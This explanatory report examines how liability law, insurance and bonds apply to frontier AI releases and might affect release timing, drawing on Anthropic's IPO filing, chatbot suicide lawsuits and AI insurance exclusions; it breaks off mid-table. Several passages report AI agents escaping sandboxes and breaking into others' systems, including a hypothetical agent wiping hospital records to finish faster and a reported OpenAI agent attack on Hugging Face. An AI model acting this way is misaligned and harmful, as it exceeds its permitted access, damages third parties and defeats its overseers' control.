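# Insurance and bonds for frontier AI releases, and their effect on when models are released

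## How insurance, bonds and liability apply to the release of an AI model

A company that releases an artificial intelligence model may have to pay for harm the model causes to other people. Liability law determines whether the company owes anything, and how much. Insurance and bonds are arrangements the company makes before any harm happens so that the money will be available. These arrangements are routine for ordinary products but far from routine for frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models of their time. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, described the difficulty in its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which it filed with the US Securities and Exchange Commission on October 26, before it sold shares to the public. In a passage quoted by National Law Review, Anthropic warned that "no single insurer, and potentially the insurance industry in the aggregate,"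 may have the capacity or the expertise to cover a catastrophic AI incident. Capacity is the amount that insurers can promise to pay on a risk and still be sure of paying. Anthropic added that it might be unable to buy cover for some AI liabilities on reasonable terms, or at all.

The warning should be discounted somewhat because companies about to sell shares commonly list many risks, as Jay Ritter of the University of Florida notes in CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*, and a company that has warned of a danger is harder to sue if it occurs. The quoted sentence is evidence that Anthropic and its lawyers think a gap in cover is possible, but it gives no dollar amount or scenario that would show the gap's size. CBS News goes further and writes that insurers have never had to write policies for AI risks. That is too strong, because Munich Re sells a policy against errors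 by AI models that pays up to $50 million, according to Hindustan Times' *AI runs into its next big obstacle*, a reprint of Wall Street Journal reporting.

### One loss, from the victim to the reinsurer

Suppose a developer releases a model that customers can run as an agent, a program that carries out long tasks on a computer with little supervision. A logistics company runs the agent on its own network. To finish its task faster, the agent breaks into a hospital group's systems and wipes the appointment records. The hospitals lose two weeks of income and have to rebuild their systems, at a total cost of $400 million. The case and its figures are invented, but the behaviour is plausible. Bloomberg Law's *What Anthropic’s IPO Reveals About AI and Insurance Exposures* quotes Anthropic's disclosure of models "circumventing network and sandbox restrictions" (a sandbox is a sealed-off space for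 running software).

The hospitals sue. Under negligence, the usual rule, they must show that the developer took less care than a reasonable developer would have. Under strict liability, they would not have to show this, because the developer would have to pay for harm it caused even if it had been careful. The court might also order the logistics company to pay part of the bill, but that company may have an indemnity, a promise in its contract that the developer will cover such losses. Sellers (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big* that Anthropic has disclosed indemnities with no cap. This example assumes that the developer must pay the whole $400 million.

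The developer pays a premium of $3 million a year for a liability policy. The limit, the most the insurer will pay, is $100 million, so the rate, the yearly premium as a percentage of the limit, is 3%. The deductible, the first part of a loss, which the policyholder pays, is $10 million. Of a $400 million loss, the developer pays the first $10 million, the insurer pays the next $100 million, and the developer pays the remaining $290 million. The developer pays $300 million of the loss in total.

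The insurer bears only the first $25 million of its $100 million. It has bought reinsurance, which is insurance for insurers, and the reinsurer must repay the other $75 million. The hospitals never deal with the reinsurer, but their chance of being paid depends on it, because the insurer would have offered a lower limit without reinsurance. Reinsurers are what matter when Anthropic writes of the industry "in the aggregate". If one flaw in one model did damage in hundreds of places in the same week, claims under the policies of the developer, its customers and their victims would all reach the same reinsurers at once.

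An exclusion, a clause that removes a named kind of loss from a policy, can mean that the insurer doesn't pay. Suppose patients were harmed because doctors lacked their records. Cyber policies usually exclude bodily injury and physical damage, according to Digi24's *Avertismentul Anthropic*, a Romanian account of a CNBC report. A developer with only a cyber policy would have to pay those patients itself, even if the policy's limit had not been reached. Bloomberg Law points out that an exclusion of claims "arising out of" AI output is broader than an exclusion of claims "for" a particular loss, and may apply to losses only incidentally linked to AI.

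Many policies contain no such clause and do not mention AI. Any cover they provide for AI losses is called silent AI cover, because the policy neither names nor excludes those losses. The policyholder may well be entitled to payment but may have to argue for it after the loss. Affirmative AI cover names AI losses and commits the insurer to pay for them, but only within the policy's definition of AI.

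Developers have already had to pay costs that their insurance did not cover. Anthropic agreed to pay authors $1.5 billion to settle a copyright case, and Semafor's *Insurers grapple with covering AI claims* (2025), citing the Financial Times, reported that some of the money would come from the company's own funds. Sellers also reports that insurance did not cover the full settlement. The claim concerned copyright rather than an accident after release, but either way the developer pays what insurance does not cover.

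### How cover changes the incentive to test

Expected annual loss is the sum, over every loss that could happen in a year, of its chance multiplied by its size. If the hospital accident is the only possible loss, and its chance is 2% a year, the expected loss is $8 million. Suppose the developer could run another round of tests before release, which would cost $3.5 million and halve the chance of the accident to 1%. The tests would prevent $4 million of expected harm, so they are worth running for society as a whole. Whether they are worth running for the developer depends on how much of the loss it would bear.

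| Developer | Its share of a $400 million loss | What it saves by testing | Does it spend $3.5 million on tests? |
|---|---|---|---|
| No insurance, able to pay in full | $400 million | $4 million | Yes |
| No insurance, assets of $200 million | $200 million | $2 million | No |
| Insured, premium stays the same | $300 million | $3 million | No |
| Insured, premium falls by $1 million after testing | $300 million | $4 million | Yes |

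The developer with $200 million is judgment-proof for the other half of the award, meaning that it cannot pay it. The prospect of owing that half therefore doesn't change what the developer does beforehand, and the hospitals go without the money. The insured developer with a fixed premium skips the tests because of moral hazard, the weaker incentive to take care when someone else pays for the harm.

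An insurer can correct this through the price. The expected payment on its $100 million limit is $2 million a year without the tests and $1 million with them, so it can take $1 million off the premium of a developer that runs them and be no worse off. With the discount, the developer makes the same decision that it would have made if it bore the whole loss. Insurers also track the loss ratio, which is claims paid divided by premiums earned. Expected claims of $2 million on a $3 million premium give a ratio of 67%, and the rest of the premium has to cover expenses, profit and the possibility that the 2% was wrong. The discount works only if the insurer can find out whether the developer ran the tests and can judge how much they reduced the risk. The table leaves out the customers and reputation that a developer would lose after an accident, which give every developer in it some further reason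 to test.

A $400 million award would not threaten the survival of the largest developers. Anthropic held $131.8 billion in cash and short-term investments on September 30, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026), and its share sale in November raised about $79 billion more. Not all of that cash would be available to pay victims, because the company has about $895 billion of purchase and lease commitments, with $69.8 billion due within twelve months. It could still settle most claims without an insurer. It would become judgment-proof only at catastrophic losses like those described in the S-1 warning, which insurers may also lack the capacity to cover. A small developer that releases a capable model would become judgment-proof at much smaller losses.

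One reason for a rich company to buy a policy that covers only a small fraction of what it could owe is to show regulators and investors that an outsider has examined the risk and put money on it. Before writing such a policy, insurers often run simulations of how frequently a model makes errors, which the Wall Street Journal's report describes as a de facto audit. Brokers and insurers quoted in the report also expect cover to restrain developers, because insurers would demand safeguards as a condition. However, they make money from selling cover, and the report contains no example of a developer that changed a model or a release date to satisfy an insurer.

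### What a bond does differently

Liability, insurance and bonds serve different purposes. When a court finds a developer liable, the developer owes damages but may be unable to pay them. Insurance transfers part of the loss to an insurer in exchange for a premium. A bond secures payment, or the performance of some duty, but the developer still bears the loss.

With a surety bond, a third party (the surety) promises to pay if the developer fails in a duty, and can then recover the money from the developer. If a $100 million surety bond replaced the insurance policy in the hospital case and the developer did not pay the award, the surety would pay the hospitals $100 million and then bill the developer for the same amount. The developer would owe $400 million in total, compared with $300 million under insurance, so its incentive to test would be as strong as if it had no cover. The hospitals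 would still be better off than with a court judgment alone, since they could collect $100 million even if the developer went bankrupt. The surety would bear the loss in that case, which is why sureties examine a client's finances closely and often ask for collateral before issuing a bond.

An assurance bond is money that a developer deposits before an activity and gets back if no defined harm or breach occurs. No third party has to take on risk. The developer must provide the whole sum at the start, which is expensive, but nobody has to pursue the developer for payment afterwards. A catastrophe bond, despite its name, works more like insurance. It is a security whose investors earn a high yield but lose their money if a defined disaster occurs, so it moves the loss from the issuer to the investors.

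### The stages of a release

A release makes a model available outside its developer, usually in stages. During internal deployment, which comes before the first stage, the developer's own staff use the model, often to write code or help build the next one. The developer can end this use by switching the model off, but internal deployment can still create liability, since an agent that gets past its network restrictions can damage other people's systems before release.

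The developer may next give access to selected customers. It has a contract with each of them and can withdraw the model within hours if something goes wrong. General availability opens the model to anyone who signs up. The model still runs on computers the developer controls, so the developer can add filters, close accounts or take the model down, but these steps can't undo what users have already done with it. Withdrawal is also costly by this stage, because customers will have built products on the model.

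When a developer releases a model with open weights, anyone can download the weights, which are the numbers the model learned in training, and run the model without the developer. The developer cannot then recall the copies, repair them, see how people use them or stop anyone from removing the safeguards. Theft of the weights has the same result, even if the developer never decided to release them. CBS News lists unauthorized access to information about Anthropic's models among the dangers in the filing.

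For an insurer, the main distinction is whether the developer can withdraw the model after release. Liability policies commonly run for a year. The developer of a hosted model can withdraw it to limit a loss, and an insurer that has lost confidence can decline to renew the policy, but copies of open weights will still be in use long after the policy has expired. The release date also matters because, according to Bloomberg Law, some affirmative policies cover only a "declared and scheduled" model in its declared use. If a developer releases a successor halfway through the policy year, the new model could have no cover until the insurer agrees to add it.

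Anthropic states in its IPO filing that it must decide for itself when a model has been tested enough to launch, and that it cannot guarantee its safeguards will be adequate, according to IT Masters Mag's *IPO de Anthropic*, a Spanish-language summary. It also told investors that progress could run "beyond our ability to evaluate and safeguard new models", as the Associated Press reports in Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI*. On the day the shares began trading, chief executive Dario Amodei promised to pace training and deployment, "taking as long as is necessary", according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO*. But the blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, interprets the filing as a sign that Anthropic will slow down only if the rest of the industry does.

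An insurer or surety would bring an outside judgment to a developer's decision about when to release a model, and a financial cost for getting it wrong. Can anyone put a defensible price on the risk of releasing a frontier model? Insurers normally work from a long record of past losses, which AI does not yet have, so what can replace it? Would the price, or the conditions attached to it, be enough to make a developer test for longer and release later than it otherwise would?

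## Establishing what a developer could be made to pay for

Liability insurance pays only what the policyholder legally owes. An insurer therefore cannot price coverage for a release until it knows who could sue the developer, what they would have to prove and what a court could award. For American developers, the answers depend largely on tort law, the rules under which someone who is harmed can claim money from whoever caused the harm. American judges made most of these rules in cases about physical accidents and have only begun to apply them to AI models. Most of the rulings described below decide only whether a case may continue.

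### What a claimant has to prove

To win in negligence, a claimant must prove that the developer owed them a duty of care, that it failed to take reasonable care, that this failure caused the harm, and that the law compensates harm of that kind. The failure to take reasonable care is often the hardest part to prove. The law professor Gabriel Weil, in *Your AI Breaks It?*, illustrates this with a driver who runs someone over in an SUV. A court asks whether the driver was speeding, texting or drunk, but not whether the driver needed such a large car or whether the trip was worth the risk to other people.

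Weil expects courts to treat a model release the same way. They would ask whether the developer had done the customary training, evaluations and red-teaming (deliberate attempts to defeat a model's safeguards), but not whether it should have released the model. A developer that had done the customary work would probably owe nothing to the victims of a scam carried out with a jailbroken model, even if its engineers had known the safeguards were unlikely to hold. If Weil is right, negligence law gives a developer a legal reason to match the industry's usual testing but little reason to go beyond it.

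Under product liability, a claimant must show that a product was defective and that the defect caused the harm. The defect may be in the product's manufacture, design or warnings. For AI models, the dispute is usually about design or warnings. Some courts call a design defective if it is less safe than an ordinary customer would expect. Others weigh its risks against its usefulness, which is close to a negligence test, as the policy writer Dean Ball notes in Hyperdimensional's *How Should AI Liability Work? (Part II)*.

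The claimant must also persuade the court that software is a product. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida allowed a mother to sue Character Technologies, whose chatbot app her son had used before his suicide. The judge treated the app as a product for claims about its design, such as its lack of age checks, but not for claims about the ideas expressed in it. In *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed* (2025), a post on his blog, Eric Goldman objects that nobody can discuss such an app's defects without discussing what it expresses. The parties later settled, so no higher court reviewed the ruling. A California state judge had earlier ruled that social media platforms were not products, but let negligence claims against them continue.

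Strict liability for abnormally dangerous activities would be the easiest route for a claimant. Someone who blasts with dynamite or keeps a tiger must pay for the kind of harm that makes the activity dangerous, however careful they were. Weil wants courts to treat the creation of powerful, poorly understood AI systems the same way. But he describes negligence as the only route clearly open under current law, although he wrote before the Florida ruling.

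Software companies have long avoided many claims by supplying programs "as is" and having customers accept terms that disclaim liability. Ball calls this software's "liability wall" and thinks it is starting to weaken. A disclaimer already offers little protection against claims from someone who never agreed to it, such as a hospital attacked by another company's AI agent.

### A chatbot and a suicide

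Sixteen-year-old Adam Raine died by suicide in 2025 after months of using ChatGPT. His parents sued OpenAI that August for wrongful death, strict product liability and negligence, as reported in Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025). Their product claim uses the customer-expectation test, according to *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* (2026).

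OpenAI disputes that ChatGPT caused Raine's death. As Thubron reports in *OpenAI blames teen's suicide on his "misuse" of ChatGPT*, the company says Raine had told the chatbot that he had had suicidal thoughts since he was 11, that people had ignored his requests for help, and that a medication had deepened his depression. These facts could reduce an award or defeat the claim. But a defendant can be liable without being the only cause of a death. The parents would have to show that the chatbot contributed substantially.

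OpenAI also says that Raine misused ChatGPT, because its terms forbid users to seek advice about self-harm. Misuse is usually a good defence only if the maker could not have foreseen it, and a company that forbids a use has plainly foreseen it. The terms also warn users not to rely on the chatbot's output, but American courts have generally refused to let makers of physical products disclaim liability for injuries, and a court that regards ChatGPT as a product may do the same. The rule against claims for purely economic loss, which limits many cyber claims, does not apply to claims over a death.

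Of the four cases considered here, this one has the most claims. A California court coordinated twelve ChatGPT cases in February 2026, according to National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026). Lawyers filed three more in October, over the suicide of a 15-year-old and two alleged cases of AI-induced psychosis, according to IT-Online's *New lawsuits allege OpenAI negligence* (2026). At least eight American states have also sued OpenAI over harm from its chatbot, according to Scripps News' *California AG calls OpenAI a ‘public nuisance’ in new lawsuit*.

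An insurer should ask what a developer knew about each danger before release. In April 2026 Judge Richard Seeborg refused to halt a federal suit over a man who killed his mother and then himself, allegedly after ChatGPT fed his delusions (Legal Newsline, *OpenAI can’t pull plug on family’s suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide*). The ruling did not decide whether OpenAI was at fault. According to the Daily Journal, Seeborg noted that a failure-to-warn claim depends on the specific risks the defendant knew about, which may differ between self-harm and harm to others. If a developer found a danger in testing and released the model without a warning, its own test results could therefore become evidence against it.

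### A criminal who uses a model for an attack

Suppose that in the earlier example a criminal gang used the model to wipe the hospital records, instead of a runaway agent wiping them. The hospitals would have a strong claim against the gang and a much weaker one against the developer. To hold the developer liable, they would have to show that it failed to take reasonable care, that the gang could not have done the same damage without the model, and that the crime was foreseeable enough for the developer to share responsibility for it.

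OpenAI is contesting a similar point in three suits over the 2025 mass shooting at Florida State University. It has asked a federal court to dismiss them, arguing that chatbots are not liable when a criminal uses factual information and that ChatGPT is not a product (Field, 2026, *OpenAI Asserts ChatGPT Not Liable For 'Third Party' Crime*). The first argument would be less persuasive in a cyberattack if the model had written the malicious code or run the attack itself, since it would have supplied more than information.

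It would also be less persuasive if the developer had foreseen the crime. British Columbia has sued OpenAI over a school shooting and alleges that the company failed to report the attacker's violent activity on ChatGPT, according to the Lithuanian report *DI agentų veikla atsidūrė teisme* from tv3.lt. A claim like this concerns what the developer did about one known user, so it could succeed even if the model was as safe as any other.

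The economic-loss rule may also limit what the hospitals can recover. Under this rule, American courts often refuse to compensate financial loss in negligence or product liability cases unless it comes with injury or property damage. Courts make exceptions, and they disagree about whether erased data counts as damaged property. If a court decides that it does, the hospitals can usually also claim the income they lost as a result, so the full $400 million is in dispute. Otherwise, they may recover nothing. Patients who suffered physical injury could sue in either case.

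### An agent that breaks into someone else's systems

When a developer's own agent carries out an intrusion, no criminal intervenes between the developer and the victim. In July 2026, about 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, for roughly two and a half days. In November, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the attack. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI removed safeguards from models it knew to be dangerous, tested them in a flawed environment and missed signs that they had escaped. It also alleges that OpenAI learned it had lost control only when Hugging Face told it about the attack. OpenAI replies that the suit singles it out for a problem that every major AI laboratory has found. According to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over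 Alleged Safety Failures*, no court has yet ruled on the allegations.

If Bonta could prove these facts, a victim could use them to show negligence. OpenAI ran the agents, so it could not blame a customer. Product liability would fit less well, because it normally applies when a maker has supplied a product to others, and OpenAI was still experimenting with these versions. Laws against hacking usually require intent, which is hard to show when no employee chose the target.

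A victim may have only a modest loss to claim. Hugging Face said that the agents accessed five customer datasets and affected no other customer-facing models, datasets or applications, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). Bonta's suit accuses OpenAI of unfair competition and of creating a public nuisance, a harm to rights that a community shares. It does not seek damages for Hugging Face, but asks the court to order safer conduct, make OpenAI return money and surrender profits, and fine each defendant $2,500 per violation.

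OpenAI told the attorney general that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. If each of 80 incidents counted as one violation by each of the two named companies, the penalties would come to $400,000. A court could instead count a violation for each customer who received a misleading safety statement, and the total would be far higher. But liability policies commonly exclude fines and do not normally pay for changes a court orders a company to make. A developer that lost a case like this might recover little from its insurer beyond legal costs.

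The incidents also show that cover for this part of the debt has to include training, testing and internal deployment. OpenAI's happened during testing, and Anthropic has disclosed intrusions by its own models during evaluations. One of the two models involved in the Hugging Face attack had not been released, according to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*. A policy that starts at public release would not cover such events. Even a policy on a model already on sale might not cover them, if it applies only to the version customers use and the developer is testing another version without safeguards.

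### Harm from modified open weights

Weil thinks it plausible that the developer of an open-weight model could be liable even if a stranger strips the model's safeguards and passes the altered copy to a third person, who uses it to do harm. Tran (2026), in *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law*, considers a Southeast Asian company that builds a medical chatbot on an American open model. If the chatbot gives false health information, the local company's responsibility is fairly clear, but the American developer's is "legally unsettled".

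Claimants could cite the Florida ruling, in which the judge allowed the mother to sue Google as the maker of a component because Google had allegedly helped to build the underlying model and integrate it into the app. Goldman's blog warns that this reasoning could make any company that supplies a model strictly liable for other people's applications. This reasoning fits open weights poorly, though, because a developer that posts files for anyone to download has usually taken no part in what others build with them.

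A claimant would still have to prove that the model was defective when it left the developer. The developer would reply that whoever removed the safeguards created the danger. The claimant's best answer is that safeguards so easy to remove were a defect from the start, and a court would then have to decide whether any open model can avoid that defect. The disclaimer in the model's licence should not bind a victim who never downloaded the files. The claim would fail altogether if the chain of events were more distant. In Weil's example, a developer's published model helps competitors catch up, which leads another laboratory to rush out a dangerous product. The victims of that product could not sue the first developer.

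### What European and Californian statutes add

The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive, which member states must write into national law, applies to products placed on the market or put into service after December 9, 2026. It treats software, including AI systems, as a product, and a claimant does not have to show that the maker was careless. A court can order the maker to disclose evidence. It can also presume a defect or a causal link if technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the claimant has shown that the defect or link is likely. The maker cannot exclude this liability by contract or reduce what it owes a victim because a third party also contributed to the harm.

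The suicide case would therefore be easier to bring in Europe than in the United States, but the directive would help little in the intrusion cases. Only individuals can claim under it, and only for death, injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to property that is not purely for professional use, and loss of data that they do not use professionally. A hospital group or a company like Hugging Face would have to sue under national negligence law. The directive also exempts open-source software that its developer supplies outside any commercial activity, and it can treat someone who substantially modifies a product as its maker.

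The proposed AI Liability Directive, a companion law, would have made it easier to prove carelessness and causation in those negligence claims. The European Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal.

California has no general liability rule for frontier models. Its legislature passed SB 1047, which Ball describes as a tort liability bill that stopped short of strict liability, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024. Anthropic had told lawmakers that if a catastrophe occurred, the developer should share liability if its safety protocol fell short of best practice and that shortfall contributed to the catastrophe. Weil objects that nobody could sue after human extinction, and that best practice may not be good enough in a field with unsolved technical problems.

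SB 53, a California law signed in 2025, requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks and report critical incidents, with penalties of up to $1 million per violation. It does not set rules for when they must compensate victims. AB 316, another California law from that year, prevents a defendant from arguing that an AI system caused the harm autonomously, but the claimant still has to prove the rest of the case.

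### Proposals to enlarge the debt

Several authors think these rules hold developers liable for too little. Weil argues that strict liability would slow a release only when the expected harm began to rival the benefits, which is when society should want a delay. Mark Geistfeld, in an abstract that Robinette has posted, identifies a cost that this argument omits. A developer's insurer would often pay for injuries that the victims' health insurance already covers, and customers would pay for the duplicate cover through higher prices. Strict liability could then leave customers worse off even if it made accidents rarer. This objection is much weaker for catastrophes whose losses exceed the victims' own insurance than for ordinary injuries.

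Strict liability doesn't address harm too large for the developer to pay for. Weil would address it with punitive damages, which a court awards on top of compensation. If a model did limited harm in a way that could easily have become a catastrophe, the developer would pay for the harm and for the uninsurable risk it had taken. His example is an AI system that runs a drug trial and manipulates people into taking part. *Insuring Emerging Risks From AI* also recommends wider punitive damages, along with strict liability for some AI harms.

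The size of the award depends on how many near misses occur for each catastrophe. Suppose a catastrophe would cost $10 trillion and courts can collect at most $100 billion from the developer. With 1,000 near misses per catastrophe, an award of $10 billion for each one would make the developer bear the full expected cost. With only ten, each award would have to be $1 trillion, which the developer could not pay. The method can cover harms up to the most that courts can collect multiplied by the number of near misses per catastrophe.

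The main objection is that near misses may be too rare for this to work. Weil accepts this objection in *The limits of liability* (2024), and in his Noema essay he suggests government approval before release as a fallback if warnings prove unlikely. Courts would also need a credible estimate of a disaster that did not happen, and the US Supreme Court has said that punitive awards should rarely be ten or more times the compensation. Even if courts upheld the awards, some states, including California, do not let insurers pay them. The developer would then have to pay them itself, which preserves its incentive to take care but gives an insurer nothing more to cover.

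*Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (Trout, 2024) draws on nuclear power law to design a form of liability that insurers could cover. It would apply to "Critical AI Occurrences", events that caused a catastrophic loss or easily could have. A statute might define them by the money lost, the type of technical failure, the weapon involved or the damage to critical infrastructure. The developer would be strictly liable and would lose most defences. It would also be exclusively liable, so in the hospital example the logistics company that ran the agent would owe nothing. In return, the law would cap the developer's liability. It would also require the developer to carry insurance.

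Weil thinks the cap makes sense if liability is mainly meant to compensate victims, but he objects that it removes the developer's reason to prevent harm above the limit. Trout replies that bankruptcy already imposes a cap, so a legal limit well above what developers could pay, backed by compulsory insurance, would increase their exposure. He adds that premiums would be prohibitive without a limit. He also doubts that a cap much higher than, say, $200 billion would make developers more careful, and expects they would scale back their activity instead.

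Anthropic's cash and share-sale proceeds total about $211 billion before its spending commitments. A $200 billion cap would no longer be well above what a developer that rich could pay, and it could reduce what the developer owes after the worst accidents. Trout's reply still holds for smaller developers, but the cap would have to be much higher for the largest ones, and insurers would have to find more capacity to support it.

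## What cover a developer can buy in late 2026

A frontier developer can buy the same liability policies as any other large technology company, and a few insurers also sell policies for AI losses specifically. Both provide little cover compared with what a developer could owe. The specialist policies pay at most about $50 million each, and OpenAI reportedly had about $300 million of cover for AI risks in 2025. Many insurers now also have permission to exclude AI from their ordinary policies, so a developer has to check the wording closely.

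### The policies a developer already has

The largest AI companies hold the usual set of corporate policies, according to brokers quoted by Hindustan Times. Insurers wrote most of these policies without AI in mind, so which one applies depends on the kind of harm and who is claiming.

General liability insurance covers claims by outsiders for bodily injury, property damage, and "personal and advertising injury", which includes defamation. A developer sued over a user's suicide would turn to this policy first. According to National Law Review, an insurer might resist the claim by arguing that the death was not an "occurrence" (roughly, an accident) because the company deployed the AI intentionally, or that an exclusion for professional services applies.

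General liability insurance would help less in the example of the agent that wipes hospital records. Under the standard American form, electronic data is not tangible property, so the insurer could refuse to pay for the lost records even if a court treated them as property when deciding what the developer owed. Claims from injured patients would be more likely to be covered.

Technology errors and omissions insurance pays when a product or service fails and someone loses money as a result. It is probably the best fit for the hospitals' $400 million claim. Daniel Woods, a researcher at the insurer Coalition, says in Andrews's *How AI liability risks are challenging the insurance landscape* that businesses may be able to claim for some incorrect chatbot answers under this kind of policy. But these policies usually exclude bodily injury, and they often exclude or underinsure AI that a company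 builds itself, according to *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (Leung, Zhang and colleagues, 2026).

Cyber insurance mainly pays for break-ins and data leaks at the policyholder. It should pay if a thief steals a developer's customer records, but it may not if the developer's own agent breaks into someone else's network, since nobody has attacked the developer. If the agent broke into hospitals' networks, the hospitals' own cyber insurers might pay them first and then sue the developer to recover the money. Thomas Bentz, a lawyer at Holland & Knight, told Andrews that some AI losses, such as bodily injury, do not fit neatly into either general liability or cyber cover.

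Directors and officers insurance protects executives when shareholders or regulators accuse them of mismanagement. It could pay for a shareholder suit after an accident, but it would pay nothing to the hospitals. According to Sellers, Anthropic disclosed in its filing that this cover is becoming more expensive. David Sacks, a member of the White House task force on AI, has suggested that an insurer could sometimes deny cover because staff had already reported the safety problem internally.

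The law firm Jones Day says in *“A-Eye” On Coverage* (2026) that many AI losses still fall within traditional policies. A table in *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, a paper from the Washington think tank CSIS, suggests much less cover. The table, which comes from the insurance industry research body the Geneva Association, sets 14 kinds of AI risk against eight kinds of corporate policy and marks 90 of the 112 combinations as excluded.

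That proportion overstates the problem, because a company needs only one policy to cover each loss. If each of the 14 risks were covered by exactly one policy, 98 of the 112 combinations of risk and policy would still be excluded. Some of the risks are excluded under all eight policies, which is more serious.

### Exclusions that already remove catastrophes

Some of the worst losses would fall outside these policies even without an AI exclusion. The standard American general liability form excludes injury and damage from war, including undeclared war and insurrection. Insurers also attach a nuclear exclusion to almost all liability policies. Cyber policies commonly exclude losses from failures of power, telecommunications or internet infrastructure outside the policyholder's control. Many insurers added communicable disease exclusions after 2020, which could rule out claims over a pathogen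 someone engineered with a model's help.

If a foreign military used a stolen model to shut down a country's power grid, an insurer could cite both the war exclusion and the infrastructure exclusion. If the developer's own runaway agent did the same damage, the infrastructure exclusion could still apply, but the war exclusion should not, because no state was behind the attack.

Whether an insurer pays can depend on the exact wording of an exclusion. In 2023 a New Jersey appeals court refused to let insurers apply an older war exclusion to the drug company Merck's losses from NotPetya, malware that the US government attributes to Russia's military. Since March 2023, Lloyd's of London, a marketplace where many insurers share risks, has required stand-alone cyber policies to exclude state-backed attacks that significantly impair a state's ability to function.

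National Law Review's *Anthropic’s IPO Filing Raises Big Insurance Question* quotes Anthropic's warning about how much the insurance industry could pay for catastrophic incidents. Even if insurers could pay more, they would not cover an excluded loss. The developer would still have to buy separate cover for that loss or persuade insurers to remove the exclusion.

### The new exclusions for generative AI

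Most American insurers use standard forms for their general liability policies, written by the Insurance Services Office (ISO), a unit of the data company Verisk. ISO published a set of generative AI exclusions in July 2025, and insurers could begin using them in January 2026.

| Form | What it removes | Effect on a claim over a chatbot user's suicide |
|---|---|---|
| CG 40 47 | Bodily injury, property damage, and personal and advertising injury arising from generative AI | Removes it |
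| CG 40 48 | Personal and advertising injury only | Leaves it covered |
| CG 35 08 | Harm from generative AI under separate cover for products and completed work | Removes it from that cover |

The insurance agents' association Big “I” reports in *Verisk to Roll Out New General Liability Exclusions for Generative AI Exposures* that Verisk defines generative AI as "a machine-based learning system or model that is trained on data" and can create content or responses, including text and code. A language model running as an agent would seem to meet this definition, since it works by producing text and code. Verisk is nevertheless considering a further exclusion for agentic AI, which would leave less room to dispute whether agents are excluded.

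Some insurers have written broader exclusions of their own. W. R. Berkley proposed to exclude any claim that involves "any actual or alleged use" of AI. CSIS points out that this wording lets the insurer invoke the exclusion even if a claimant only alleges that AI was involved. Policyholder Pulse, a law blog, quotes a Hamilton Insurance Group clause that excludes claims "in any way involving" generative AI.

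An AI exclusion such as CG 40 47 affects an AI developer far more than other companies, because it would leave the developer with little cover for the product it sells. The developer would still be covered for accidents such as a visitor tripping on its stairs. A builder with the same exclusion is still covered for most of its accidents, including collapsing scaffolding.

### An option to exclude is not yet an exclusion

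State insurance commissioners have approved more than 80% of insurers' requests to exclude AI losses from corporate policies, according to April 2026 reporting by The Information, cited by CSIS. More than 60 property and casualty insurers filed for AI exclusions in 2026. These figures show that insurers want the option and regulators rarely refuse it, but not how many policies now exclude AI.

ISO writes an exclusion form, an insurer files it with a state, and the regulator approves it or lets it take effect. The insurer may then attach the form to a policy, usually at renewal. The policyholder's cover doesn't change until the insurer attaches it.

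The most widely quoted count measures one of the middle stages. Rosanes reports in *The AI clause that may already be on your contractor client's policy* that Trades Coverage, which sells insurance to contractors, searched state filings up to July 31 and found 4,078 records of generative AI exclusions, 2,369 of them in force. Bloomberg Law gives the same 2,369 as the number of exclusions that insurers had filed. Either way, these are state-level records, so an insurer that files one form in 40 states could account for 40 of them. The 2,369 records average about 47 per jurisdiction across 49 states and the District of Columbia, which is consistent with several dozen insurers filing nearly everywhere.

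A company can appear in such counts without excluding anything, as American International Group (AIG) does. AI Central's *The coverage gap* reports that AIG told the Illinois regulator it had "no plans to implement" its exclusion. A spokesman later said that AIG adopts the standard forms automatically. Bloomberg Law reports that the rollout of AI exclusions has been limited so far. It argues that policyholders should worry more about older exclusions for cyber, data and professional services, which insurers can also use against AI claims.

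CSIS accepts that most existing policies are generally understood to cover AI, so its claim that insurers are regulating AI "by withdrawal" is premature. Exclusions could still become the norm at the next round of renewals, as CSIS says, because an insurer with an approved exclusion form can add it to policies quickly after a large loss.

State filings are also a poor guide to the cover frontier developers can get. Large companies with unusual risks often buy from surplus lines insurers, which generally do not need state approval for their policy forms. Such an insurer could exclude AI from a developer's policy without adding to either count.

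Marsh, the largest insurance broker, objects to the exclusions. Nick Studer, who runs its broking business, told leading insurers in a letter that excluding AI would be a "backward step" that would make cover less certain and cause more disputes. Marsh will advise clients to look elsewhere if an insurer imposes an exclusion. It earns its money by arranging cover, so it has an interest in keeping policies broad. But its point about disputes is a good one, because as more ordinary software includes generative AI, insurers and policyholders will have to argue in more claims about whether AI contributed to the loss.

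But silent cover also causes disputes, and the broker Aon says that more than 90% of insured AI risk is silent. CSIS also quotes the reinsurance broker Lockton Re as saying that general liability insurers do not currently model or price AI risks. An insurer that has charged nothing for a risk has a reasonable case for excluding it or charging for it separately. Even Studer accepts in the letter that agents and autonomous decisions raise new problems that brokers, insurers and clients will have to work out together.

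### Policies written for AI losses

Four names come up most often among the sellers of affirmative AI cover. One is Munich Re, a large reinsurer. The others, Armilla, Testudo and the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), are young companies that design and sell policies while established insurers put up most of the money for claims. The table draws on Leung and colleagues and on Sharon Goldman (2025), in *Who covers the damage when an AI agent goes rogue?*

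| Seller | What the policy covers | Main buyers |
|---|---|---|
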